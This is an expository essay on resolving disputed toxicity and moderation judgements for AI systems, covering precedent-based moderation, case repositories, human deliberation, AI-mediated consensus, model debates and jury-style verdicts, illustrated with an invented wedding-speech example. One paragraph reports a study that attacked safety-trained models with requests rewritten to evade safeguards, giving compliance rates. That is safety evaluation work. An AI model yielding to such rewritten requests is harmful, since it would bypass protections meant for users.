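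The equivalent in ethics is *casuistry*. A casuist starts with a case that hardly anyone disputes, such as killing an attacker when there is no other way to survive, then changes the circumstances (the person attacked could have run away, or the attacker only wanted a purse) to see when the verdict no longer holds. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace the name to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries, and note that modern scholars rejected the method as open to manipulation. The method appeals to people who work on AI partly because raters can agree that a joke is toxic without agreeing on a theory of toxicity. But the scholars' suspicion is reasonable, since someone with enough past cases to choose from can find support for almost any verdict.

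### Three precedents for one speech

Suppose the groom has asked a friend for a speech with jokes about his nationality, and several guests share that nationality. A company has three earlier decisions on file, all invented here:

| Earlier request | Verdict | Similarity to the wedding speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Welsh comedian wants jokes about the Welsh for her own show | Write them | The person the jokes are about wants them | The audience chose to hear them |
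| A manager wants jokes about Polish drinking for a Polish colleague's farewell party, as a surprise | Refuse | Other people of that nationality will be in the room | The colleague hasn't asked for them |
| A best man wants jokes about the groom's baldness | Write them | It is a speech at a wedding | The jokes are about one man |

Ben, who thinks a friendly joke needs only the groom's consent, follows the comedian's case and distinguishes the farewell party because the colleague never asked. Anna, who thinks the groom can't consent for his guests, follows the farewell party. She distinguishes the comedian's case because people who buy tickets to a comedy show accept the risk, and a cousin at a wedding hasn't. Someone who picks the earlier request that looks most similar will probably choose the bald groom, which is the least useful of the three because the wedding setting isn't what makes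 the new request difficult.

Ben could sum up the file as "jokes about a nationality are fine if the person they are about wants them", and Anna as "jokes about a nationality are fine if nobody of that nationality has to sit through them". Both rules fit all three decisions, but they give opposite answers for the wedding. To choose between them, the company would need a precedent in which the target wanted the jokes and other people had to listen, and whoever decided that case would also have had no precedent to settle it.

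### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned reasoning from precedent into a procedure that a person or a language model can follow:

1. *Retrieval.* A program represents each text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. *Selection.* A person or a model marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applying.
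3. *Verdict.* The program takes the most common decision among the marked cases. In a tie, the tied decision with the closest precedent wins, and if nobody marked any case, the closest of all 15 decides.

If a person marks five comments as precedents for a new comment, and moderators had removed three of the five, the program removes the new comment too, regardless of her own opinion of it. Chen and Zhang didn't ask for reasons, because full arguments would take too much work.

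They compared the procedure with judgement under written guidelines. In one task, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the other, 60 people on a paid survey platform rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group of these raters had seen toxic posts but never been a target, and the other had also been a target. A GPT-4 model did both tasks.

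This table gives the gain in accuracy over written guidelines, in percentage points:

| Group | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with an existing record. For Reddit comments, an answer was accurate if it matched what the moderators had done. For toxicity, it had to match the average rating, rounded to a whole number, from people with the same experience in the earlier survey by Kumar and colleagues. The results therefore show that past decisions predict other past decisions better than written guidelines do. That is useful to a community that wants its moderators to be consistent, but it doesn't show that the moderators were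 right.

The toxicity test also gave precedents a built-in advantage. Average ratings rarely reach the ends of a scale, while a single rater may well give a post a 1 or a 5. So a procedure that can only return past averages will tend to land closer to the target than a person giving their own opinion, even if the precedents are poorly chosen.

The human samples were small too. Each person judged one batch of ten texts, and there was one batch for r/Coronavirus, two for r/Games and three for r/AmItheAsshole. The largest gain for people therefore comes from ten comments, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045).

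Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole was different because its moderators were lenient. The moderators tended to allow doubtful comments, such as those about stories that might be invented, so there was less ambiguity for precedents to resolve. This is plausible, but the study includes only one such community.

### Why the precedents had to be binding

After marking the precedents, each participant also gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow the precedents. Chen and Zhang could therefore check whether showing people similar cases as examples was enough to improve accuracy. It was not enough in the four groups where the full procedure helped. Participants in those groups had just read 15 relevant decisions and picked out the ones that applied, but their own verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who used guidelines.

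People were apparently better at recognising a similar case than at accepting its outcome. Counting several decisions also reduces the effect of an occasional bad choice. Either way, the gain depended on not letting participants make the final decision, much as precedent binds a judge who would have ruled differently.

The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where the free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines, a significant difference. Binding precedents added little. Chen and Zhang couldn't run the comparison with the model because the precedents didn't all fit in one prompt.

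### Similar words and similar cases

More recent studies found that the benefit depends heavily on the system and on how it chooses its precedents. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. They gave each model a full set of written rules, then added the five most similar past decisions. They counted an answer as correct only if it identified the rule a text broke, or correctly indicated that the text broke none.

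| Test | Model | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | Jev | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| | Laya | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| A wider range of Reddit communities | Jev | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| | Laya | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | Jev | 29.4% | 51.6% |
| | Laya | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev improved every time, but half of the Reddit comments were harmless, so a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50% on the second test. The Facebook results are more impressive because the model had to choose among 41 policies. Jev still scored 52.5% on a version of that test in which Mazzoni and Failla removed the written policy and replaced the policy names in the precedents with arbitrary codes. It could carry over a verdict without being given the rule behind it. This is useful when nobody can put the rule into words, but the verdict comes without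 a reason that a user could dispute.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written policy with examples of past decisions as guidance for models moderating posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only 2.7% of the posts were unsafe, too few for this difference to be meaningful. Using examples was slower and more expensive, partly because many of them included images.

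The researchers tried several ways of choosing ten examples for each type of violation. Typical examples, close to the average of all posts with that label, generally worked best. The examples most similar to the post under review did much worse, because the models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This result may not apply to Chen and Zhang's method, which also relies on similarity, because they retrieved from a pool that contained both kept and removed comments. In the Bluesky study, the similar examples were all violations, and the harmless ones came from verified organisations such as news media and universities. A harmless but crude joke would therefore have been compared with many rude posts but no other harmless crude jokes.

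Similar wording is the least reliable guide to precedent when the important difference between cases lies outside the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation systems, examined one example, reclaimed slurs. None of the systems reliably agreed with the communities concerned, and all failed most often on language reclaimed within Black communities. Two posts with identical words would have identical embeddings, so retrieval by text alone would return the same precedents for both. A company could add the speaker and audience to each case, if it knows them, but it would first have to decide that they matter.

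### Building a repository of cases

Moderators already have a large record of decisions, but a company that builds a chatbot may have few suitable ones. Feng and colleagues, a group that includes Chen and Zhang, propose a way to create them. They tried parts of it on requests for legal advice:

1. They collected 33 *seed cases*, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data asks what his legal strategy should be.
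2. They held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who looked at different styles of response, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. The experts discussed which styles were appropriate and what their choice depended on. For the game company, these *dimensions* included where it operated, whether minors played its games and what kind of data it collected.
3. GPT-4 wrote variants of a seed case along one dimension. In one variant, the game company's advertisers collect no data. In another, they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company.
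4. Members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each response is, on scales from 1 to 5, and correct variants that make no sense.

The wedding speech might have three variants: the groom asked for the jokes, he knows about them but didn't ask, or they are a surprise. If raters accept the first two and reject the third, their judgment depends on whether he knows about the jokes beforehand. Three unrelated precedents can't show this, because they differ in several ways at once.

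But dimensions can interact. The groom's consent may be enough at a dinner for four but not at a wedding with thirty of his relatives. Someone would therefore have to judge combinations of settings, and five dimensions with three settings each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations for a single seed case.

Feng and colleagues describe how to build a repository and give examples of what it would contain. They don't show that using it improves a model's behaviour, and they were still looking for a way to tell when they had collected enough judgements. Caputo also noted that nobody had yet used this approach to train a language model.

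In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since tried something similar, training two small models to reason about harmful requests using either detailed safety rules or brief rules with example cases. They then attacked the models with requests rewritten to get past their safeguards. Under one such attack, a version of Meta's Llama 3 gave in to 38.0% of the requests after training with detailed rules and 30.5% after training with cases. The other model's rates hardly differed, at 79.9% and 78.6%. The models trained with cases also did better on safe requests that sound dangerous. These results are encouraging, but the study tested whether models refuse requests they clearly should refuse, not how they judge borderline jokes.

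### Which similarities count

The main objection to all these methods is that a decided case doesn't show how to apply it to new ones. Caputo takes an example from H.L.A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat as he enters a church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this alone whether he has to use the same hand, or whether it matters where the hat goes afterwards. Cass Sunstein, who defends reasoning by analogy, accepts that any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways. A judge therefore needs some idea of which similarities are relevant, and that can't be learned from the cases.

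Chen and Zhang's instructions to the model define a relevant decision as one where the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. Any two comments have some similarities, so the model has to decide which ones matter, just as it has to decide what counts as harmful under a principle such as "be harmless".

In Feng and colleagues' proposal, experts name the dimensions that matter in a case. Caputo objects that this limits the possible readings to those the experts think of, and builds in their biases. Lawyers may be good judges of what matters in a question about data protection, but it is less clear who the experts on wedding jokes are. A panel of comedians would probably name different dimensions from a panel of immigrants.

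Sunstein answers that general principles are worse. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will, and Justice Holmes compared this with compulsory vaccination. In Sunstein's view, Holmes was really reasoning from a very broad principle of public welfare and failed to test it against other precedents. The argument has some merit, but it is also convenient, because one can blame a hidden principle whenever an analogy turns out badly. Sunstein later conceded that choosing between analogies requires some theory.

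Caputo responds by proposing to combine cases with principles. Members of the public would first choose principles, as they did for the public's constitution. A model would then write cases that test what each principle means, and people would decide them and explain why. When people who started from different principles reach the same verdict, the case would become a fixed reference for later comparisons. He also wants the public to discuss which similarities should count, so that neither experts nor the model settle this alone. He says the proposal needs experiments, and he has since begun working with the University of Washington team behind the case repositories.

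The reasons are probably the most valuable part of the record. If the file on the Welsh comedian includes the reason "she was joking about herself", a later rater knows what to look for. The verdict alone fits both Anna's rule and Ben's. But the fixed points would tend to be clear cases such as the comedian's, and people with different reasons would still disagree about the wedding. Adding more fixed points would leave fewer cases open, but it would not settle which precedent is closer to those that remain.

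### Old mistakes and first deciders

Following a precedent repeats the earlier decision, whether or not that decision was a good one. Chen and Zhang's procedure treats past judgements as a reliable source of truth, and Mazzoni and Failla warn that retrieved precedents may reproduce old inconsistency and bias.

The Bluesky study suggests how unreliable a real moderation record can be. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that the platform had labelled as violations and judged 16.3% of them safe. They also reviewed the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to those and judged 34.6% unsafe. The reviewers were researchers rather than professional moderators, so some of the errors may be theirs. Still, if a company counts every unlabelled post as a decision to allow it, its precedents will include many posts that no moderator looked at. Bluesky also assigns six of its nine main labels automatically,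 so a model trained on this record partly learns to copy another program's decisions.

Even if no rater makes a mistake, later decisions can depend heavily on who decides the first case. Suppose 60% of suitable raters would allow jokes like the groom's and 40% would not. If one randomly chosen rater decides the first such case, the minority view has a 40% chance of becoming the precedent. A panel of three that decides by majority lowers this only to about 35%, and a panel of fifteen to about 21%. Later raters who follow the precedent add matching decisions to the file, which can look like growing agreement even though nobody has changed their mind.

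Common law courts can correct a mistaken precedent by overruling it. Sunstein once listed *Roe v. Wade*, the US decision that recognised a right to abortion, among the fixed points of American law, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Chen and Zhang's procedure has no such step. A participant who thinks the moderators were wrong to remove a similar joke can only mark that case as "doesn't apply". The record will look as if she found a difference between the jokes, when she actually disagreed with the decision.

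## What discussion changes in people's judgements

If that participant could talk to the moderators, she might convince them that they were wrong to remove the joke, or they might convince her. *Deliberation* is a process in which people exchange reasons about a question before they decide it. A poll collects people's answers without requiring them to respond to anyone else's reasons. In bargaining, people can make trades without changing their opinions. For example, one rater might accept a ban on nationality jokes in return for a rule that allows swearing. Language models can debate too, but that doesn't require any person to reconsider anything.

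Discussion is rare in practice. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that disagreements were resolved by simple majority in 48 datasets, by bringing in extra raters in 27, by discarding disputed texts in 9 and by holding meetings in only 8.

### Setting up a discussion

Organisers influence the result of a discussion partly by choosing which cases to discuss. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a sensible way to choose them. Annotators first judged each sample on their own, then looked at the majority's answers and flagged any they disagreed with. Each language group then discussed the flagged samples, and whoever had flagged a sample explained why.

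The groups usually reached a consensus. When they couldn't, they sometimes recorded "No consensus". If they agreed that nobody could tell without more information, such as who was speaking, they recorded "Cannot say". A majority vote does not distinguish between these two outcomes. For example, Anna and Ben might agree on "Cannot say" for the dinner joke if they knew nothing about the wedding, but "No consensus" would be more accurate once they knew all about it.

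The order of the questions matters too. Schouten and colleagues called disagreements "conditional" when they merely followed from an earlier one. Two raters who disagree about whom a joke targets will probably disagree about what it implies about that person, so they should start with the target.

It also matters who takes part in the discussion. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) analysed more than 236,000 ratings and found that social groups differ in how they want moderators to treat comments that they themselves consider toxic. If few moderators come from a group, that group can end up with less protection from such comments. Discussion doesn't automatically fix this, because three people who aren't Asian could talk for an hour about a joke about Asian people and still miss the harm that Asian raters saw in the study by Suvarna and colleagues.

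Organisers also decide what participants learn. Facts about the groom help them judge his speech, while a count of other people's votes may just push them towards the majority. A moderator can draw out quiet people but can also steer the group by how she words the question. The group might produce a verdict on the speech, a rule for similar speeches, or a record of its reasons and remaining disagreements. If it has to deliver a verdict, members have some reason to play down their doubts.

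### Allowing people to call a case irresolvable

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, gave people a way to express such doubts. They recruited 316 crowdworkers in the United States for two tasks: deciding whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. Neither task is about toxicity, but sarcasm, like toxicity, has no shared definition.

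The experiment had four stages, which started an hour apart:

1. Workers labelled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence.
2. The program formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their labels in a text chat.
3. They returned for a second round of discussion. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".
4. They saw one another's final answers and said why the disagreement had or hadn't ended.

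After excluding groups that had lost too many members, the researchers had 308 discussions to analyse, a third of them between just two people.

Discussion made workers more accurate on the 25 sentences about people and places that had known answers. Two smaller groups, of 24 and 26 workers, reconsidered their labels without discussion, and one of them also saw how others had voted. Neither group improved detectably. This suggests that hearing other workers' reasons helped more than just taking a second look or knowing that others disagreed. Workers said their partners had pointed out overlooked details, corrected false assumptions, or referred them back to the definition of "lived in".

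Groups were less likely to agree if their members attributed the disagreement to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did, other things being equal. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so failing to agree may have led some of them to call the case subjective.

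Groups whose members wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. The researchers found this surprising. Perhaps one person often had the decisive argument and wrote most of the messages. Or people who can't agree may keep replying to one another, which evens out their contributions. Neither explanation is a reason for organisers to let one person dominate.

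### Context for some comments, discussion for others

Discussion can't supply a fact that nobody in the group knows. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, therefore tried to find out which comments needed context and which needed discussion. Raters placed each comment on a toxicity scale, but instead of one point they marked a range of ratings that they would accept. If the range of rater $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, ambiguity is the average width of the $N$ ranges:

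$$M_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i-l_i)$$

Disagreement depends on how little the ranges overlap. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the formula corrects for width:

$$M_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\big(O_{ij}-(u_j-l_j)\big)$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of rater $i$'s range that lies inside rater $j$'s. Suppose Anna accepts ratings from 0.6 to 0.8 for the dinner joke and Ben accepts 0.1 to 0.3. Ambiguity is only 0.2. Disagreement is also 0.2, which means their ranges overlap less than chance would predict. If both accepted anything from 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity would be 0.6 and disagreement −0.4.

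These scores measure how unsure each rater feels, which is not quite the same as whether the text is ambiguous. If Anna and Ben read the joke differently and each felt certain, the formulas would count this as disagreement, even though the joke's ambiguity caused it.

Chen and Zhang tested the idea on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Each comment received five ratings with no help, five with the comment it replied to, and five with new guidelines. The guidelines came from other crowdworkers, who had discussed their disagreements in a chat and had to propose a rule for similar cases. The experiment therefore shows how rules from a discussion affect people who weren't in it, but not whether the discussion changed the participants' minds.

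| Comments | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% with the most ambiguity | Context | Ambiguity fell by 25.7% |
| The 10% with the most disagreement | Guidelines from discussion | Disagreement fell by 11.2% |
| All 50 | Context | Ambiguity fell, disagreement rose by 3.5% (not significant) |
| All 50 | Guidelines from discussion | No significant change in either |

The first two results are significant but come from five comments each. Extreme scores also tend to be less extreme when new people rate the same comments. That probably doesn't fully explain the improvements, since neither group of comments improved significantly with the other remedy. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each of the most uncertain comments the remedy it seemed to need, average ambiguity and disagreement across all 50 fell, but not significantly.

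The guidelines help to explain the weak overall effect, because the crowdworkers had turned their discussions back into general principles. One was that statements about policies, not people, aren't toxic. That works for a complaint about parking rules but not for the earlier example of a post that calls disabled people a burden on the economy, which is about both policy and people. Another was that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic, which leaves raters to decide what is condescending.

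### Separating disputes about wording from disputes about cases

A discussion can get stuck if one person is criticising a rule's wording while another is defending a verdict. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a website of the same name for groups that write their own policies. Anyone can add a case to a draft policy. They then say separately whether the current wording would allow it and whether the policy *should* allow it. If the wording allows something that most people have voted to forbid, the website shows a warning and suggests an edit.

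Anna and Ben might both think the jokes in the wedding speech should be allowed but disagree about whether a rule against "demeaning jokes" forbids them. Then they only need to reword the rule. If Anna votes to forbid the jokes and Ben votes to allow them, rewording the rule won't help until one of them changes their mind or they both accept some way to settle the disagreement.

Kuo and colleagues tested the site with 68 students in two university classes, who wrote rules for using AI in their coursework. Each class had one group with the full site and one with a version that offered no special support for cases. After three days the students voted on their policies:

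| | Class 1, basic site | Class 1, full site | Class 2, basic site | Class 2, full site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |

The two groups in the second class produced eight and seven well-supported policies, so the gap between their percentages came mainly from the full site reducing the number of unpopular ones. That saves people time, but it doesn't mean they resolved more disagreements. The full site also included AI assistants that suggested cases and edits, so the cases may not explain the whole effect. With only two groups using each version, a few persuasive students could also have made a large difference.

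Students with the full site found it easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed. They also based more of their edits on cases that someone else had raised (32%, compared with 19%). But students from outside the classes saw no significant difference in quality between the two sets of policies. Some preferred the full site's rules because they were more specific, while others found them too detailed to follow.

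### Forums and the Habermas Machine

Companies that want the public's opinion need larger groups. In a *deliberative poll*, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a sample of the population fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced background material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then fills in the questionnaire again. Meta and Stanford University have used this format for community forums on chatbots. Comparing the two questionnaires shows how opinions changed, but not whether the reading, the experts or the other participants changed them. People who agree on general policies or principles may still disagree about whether a particular joke is toxic.

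Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an attempt to help people find common ground more quickly. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public discussion. It works like this:

1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
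3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the program combines these predicted rankings as in an election.
4. The members rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The models revise the statement in the same way, and the members vote again.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023 and rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer than those of human mediators. But *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at just over 56%, a fairly small advantage.

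Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), co-written by Tessler, adds that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. The team found similar results in a demographically representative UK sample, although opinions shifted in the same direction across groups only on some topics.

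*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants never interact directly, so they can't ask one another what they mean. This very controlled form of deliberation protects quieter people from interruption, but it also leaves the models to select which reasons everyone else reads.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports another objection, from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never made consensus its goal. A more practical problem is that a statement people agree on may not settle a borderline case. Anna and Ben could both endorse the statement "Jokes about nationality can be affectionate, but speakers should consider everyone in the room." It summarises their views reasonably well but doesn't show whether a chatbot should write the speech. A program that searches for the draft with the most predicted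 support is likely to choose such a sentence, for the same reason that vague statements do well on Polis.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A forum on chatbots that used an AI facilitator could therefore lose some of the critics whose views are most needed.

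### Models that deliberate among themselves

It would be much cheaper to have models hold the discussion instead of people. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 quarrels from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, chosen because they had divided commenters most. In one version, two models gave verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and could then revise their verdicts, for up to four rounds.

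| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT and Gemini reached agreement after the first round on about 290 of the 1,000 posts, but GPT changed its verdict on only six. Nearly all of these agreements therefore came from Gemini changing its verdict. GPT may have had better arguments, but the result would be the same if it simply tended to keep its first verdict. When the models answered in turn and could read earlier verdicts, GPT became much more likely to follow the others, so a developer could change the outcome by changing the order in which the models answer.

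People are also stubborn and follow whoever speaks first. Newer models may behave differently from these three. But even models that weighed every argument perfectly couldn't replace a panel of people for this purpose. Models can only discuss what is in the post or in their training, while people can add what they know from experience. Three models aren't a sample of any population, so their agreement doesn't show what the public would conclude. Nobody who has to live with the decision has accepted it. Developers can still use such debates to collect arguments that a human group might overlook.

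### Changed labels and changed minds

Suppose Anna labels the dinner joke toxic, talks to Ben and a third rater, and then changes her label. Several things could have happened:

- She learned that the groom had asked for the joke, which she hadn't known.
- The group agreed that the question was whether the speaker means to demean anyone, and she had been answering a different one.
- Ben convinced her that a friendly joke doesn't need the consent of every guest.
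- She still disagreed, but two people were against her and she wanted to finish.

Only the third is a change of value, but the dataset will record "not toxic" each time. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about people who move from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to a chatbot. They may have reconsidered, or they may be tired or deferring to something that sounds authoritative.

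Organisers could learn more by asking Anna to judge new cases alone after the discussion. If she had only lacked a fact, she should still reject a similar joke that the groom didn't ask for. If she has changed her view about consent, she should now accept other friendly jokes about the guests. If she gave way under pressure, she may return to her old label once she is alone. None of the experiments above included such a test, so they don't show how often discussion changes people's values.

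The gains they show mostly have simpler explanations. Workers became more accurate about people and places because somebody pointed out a detail or a definition. Context reduced ambiguity on Wikipedia, and PolicyCraft helped students see whether they were arguing about wording. Such help would resolve many disagreements about quotations, reports and satire. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues argue that some moral disagreements persist even after good discussion, because coherent moral views can support opposite answers. In those cases, they suggest helping people understand their own and their opponents' values rather than aiming for agreement.

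Some of the change in people's judgements after a discussion may come from learning what others think rather than from hearing their reasons. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people judge quarrels from r/AmItheAsshole twice. Between the two judgements, some of them saw how Reddit's users had voted, but no arguments. This raised the share of judgements that weakened, meaning that the verdict changed or confidence fell, from 5.3% to 15.9%. Becoming less sure after learning that most people disagree can be reasonable. But researchers who only compare opinions before and after deliberation will attribute to the discussion some changes that a vote count alone would have caused.

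Schaekermann and colleagues looked for conformity in groups that had split two to one. About half of these groups adopted the majority's label, which the researchers took as evidence that their method discouraged groupthink. This is weak evidence, because the other half includes groups that stayed divided. A better test would compare how often the majority won over the dissenter with how often the dissenter won over the majority. The workers also had a reason to converge, because they expected a bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer.

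Discussion can also push people further apart. When like-minded people discuss an issue, they often end up with more extreme opinions than they started with, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. If a panel of comedians and a panel of immigrants discussed the wedding speech separately, the two panels could disagree more than before. Mixed groups are one remedy, but they work less well if people treat each other as opponents. For *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) asked 432 Americans to write notes adding context to misleading political posts, first alone and then in pairs.

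Experts rated the joint notes about 17% more helpful, although some of that gain may come from having a second attempt. The rating rose by 0.76 points out of 10 in pairs who didn't know each other's party, but by only 0.16 in pairs who did. Every pair had a second attempt, so that can't explain the difference. In a discussion of toxic text, hiding who people are may reduce hostility, but it also hides whether a speaker belongs to the group that a joke is about.

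### Who bears the cost

Members of targeted groups often know things that other raters don't, so a good panel needs them, but they also have the hardest job. A Polish rater who discusses ten jokes about Poles with two strangers has to read all ten, explain why some of them hurt, and perhaps hear that she is too sensitive. If she is the only Pole, the others may also treat her opinion as that of every Pole. Organisers can invite several members of the group, pay them properly, and reuse their written reasons so that they don't have to explain them again to every panel. A written procedure like the Habermas Machine's might make it easier to object, although the minorities it gave extra weight were people with less common opinions, not necessarily members of minority groups.

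Even without these drawbacks, discussion is expensive. Chen and Zhang paid four people $20 each for an hour-long session on ten comments, or about $8 per comment, compared with about $3.50 for five separate ratings of a comment. The discussions also needed a facilitator to match people who were online at the same time. Schaekermann and colleagues lost more than a fifth of their workers before the last stage. Automating the mediator brings limited savings because, as *Habermolt* (2026) notes, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

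At Chen and Zhang's rate of $8 per comment, a service would pay $8 million to discuss a million doubtful comments. It could discuss a thousand for $8,000 and use the results as rules or precedents for the rest. But in Chen and Zhang's experiment, the rules from discussion had no significant effect across all 50 comments.

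## When a disputed case counts as settled

Discussing every doubtful comment would take too much time and effort, and some people would still disagree at the end. Meanwhile, the chatbot has to write the wedding speech or refuse. Calling the case settled can mean any of four things, and Anna, who still objects to the jokes, has a different answer to each.

| Why the case counts as settled | What this requires | What Anna can still say |
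|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | Every person's consent | "I don't agree", which is enough to reopen the case |
| A majority decides | A list of who may vote | The wrong people voted |
| An accepted authority rules | People who accept its right to decide even when they dislike the result | It decided wrongly or exceeded its powers |
| Different groups keep different standards | A way to tell which group's standard applies | The jokes reach people outside the group |

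Unanimity, which sounds like the fairest of these, gives every person a veto. If the chatbot refuses to write the jokes until everyone agrees, Anna gets her way without convincing anybody.

Majority votes avoid this but can hide how many raters were outvoted. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 once the test properly counted the labels of raters outside the majority.

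An authority can end a dispute without showing who was right. Courts sometimes make final decisions that most lawyers consider mistaken. Similarly, a ruling can determine what the chatbot should write while people go on arguing about whether the jokes are toxic.

### Juries of users

Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang proposed *digital juries* in 2020 as a more democratic way to decide disputed posts. The platform selects a few users, briefs them, shows them a case and collects their verdict. It then either enforces the verdict or treats it as advice.

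Fan and Zhang tested content moderation by jury with 82 people in groups of six. They compared three procedures: the platform announced its decision and reasons, jurors voted without seeing one another's votes, or jurors talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting. Participants found the juries fairer and more trustworthy than the platform's usual practice, but no more effective. Participants disagreed about whether a platform should have to obey a jury.

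These participants had a say in the verdicts, unlike most users whose posts a platform removes. A user who loses might also wonder whether the same jury would decide a similar case the same way. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by changing jurors' pseudonyms so that a jury could meet again without realising it. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority. If that majority usually wins, the verdict depends heavily on who is chosen for the jury.

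### Predicting a jury's verdict

Suppose each person in one group would call the wedding jokes toxic with probability 0.7, and each person in another with probability 0.3. A jury with nine people from the first group and three from the second has an expected share of "toxic" votes of

$$\frac{9 \times 0.7 + 3 \times 0.3}{12} = 0.6$$

With three people from the first group and nine from the second, the share is 0.4. The verdict has probably changed, even though nobody's opinion has. If the jurors vote independently, at least seven of the twelve will vote "toxic" about 68% of the time with the first jury and 14% with the second. Each jury splits evenly about 18% of the time.

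Gordon and colleagues built a system that makes this choice of jurors explicit:

1. A developer describes who should fill each of twelve seats, for example "a Black woman" or "a conservative".
2. The program picks people who fit these descriptions from the raters in an existing dataset.
3. A model predicts how toxic each of them would find the new text, much as a film service predicts what a customer will enjoy.
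4. The program averages the twelve predictions, repeats this with many other juries that fit the same descriptions, and reports the verdict of the median jury.

Taking the median removes most of the variation caused by the random draw. In the example with two groups, if the system's predictions were accurate, it would almost always return "toxic" for the first mix and "not toxic" for the second.

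The researchers trained the system on the survey by Kumar and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.61 points on average. A classifier that made one prediction per text was off by 0.90, and a version whose only information about raters was their group membership was off by 0.81. Most of the gain therefore came from modeling how individuals differ from others in their groups.

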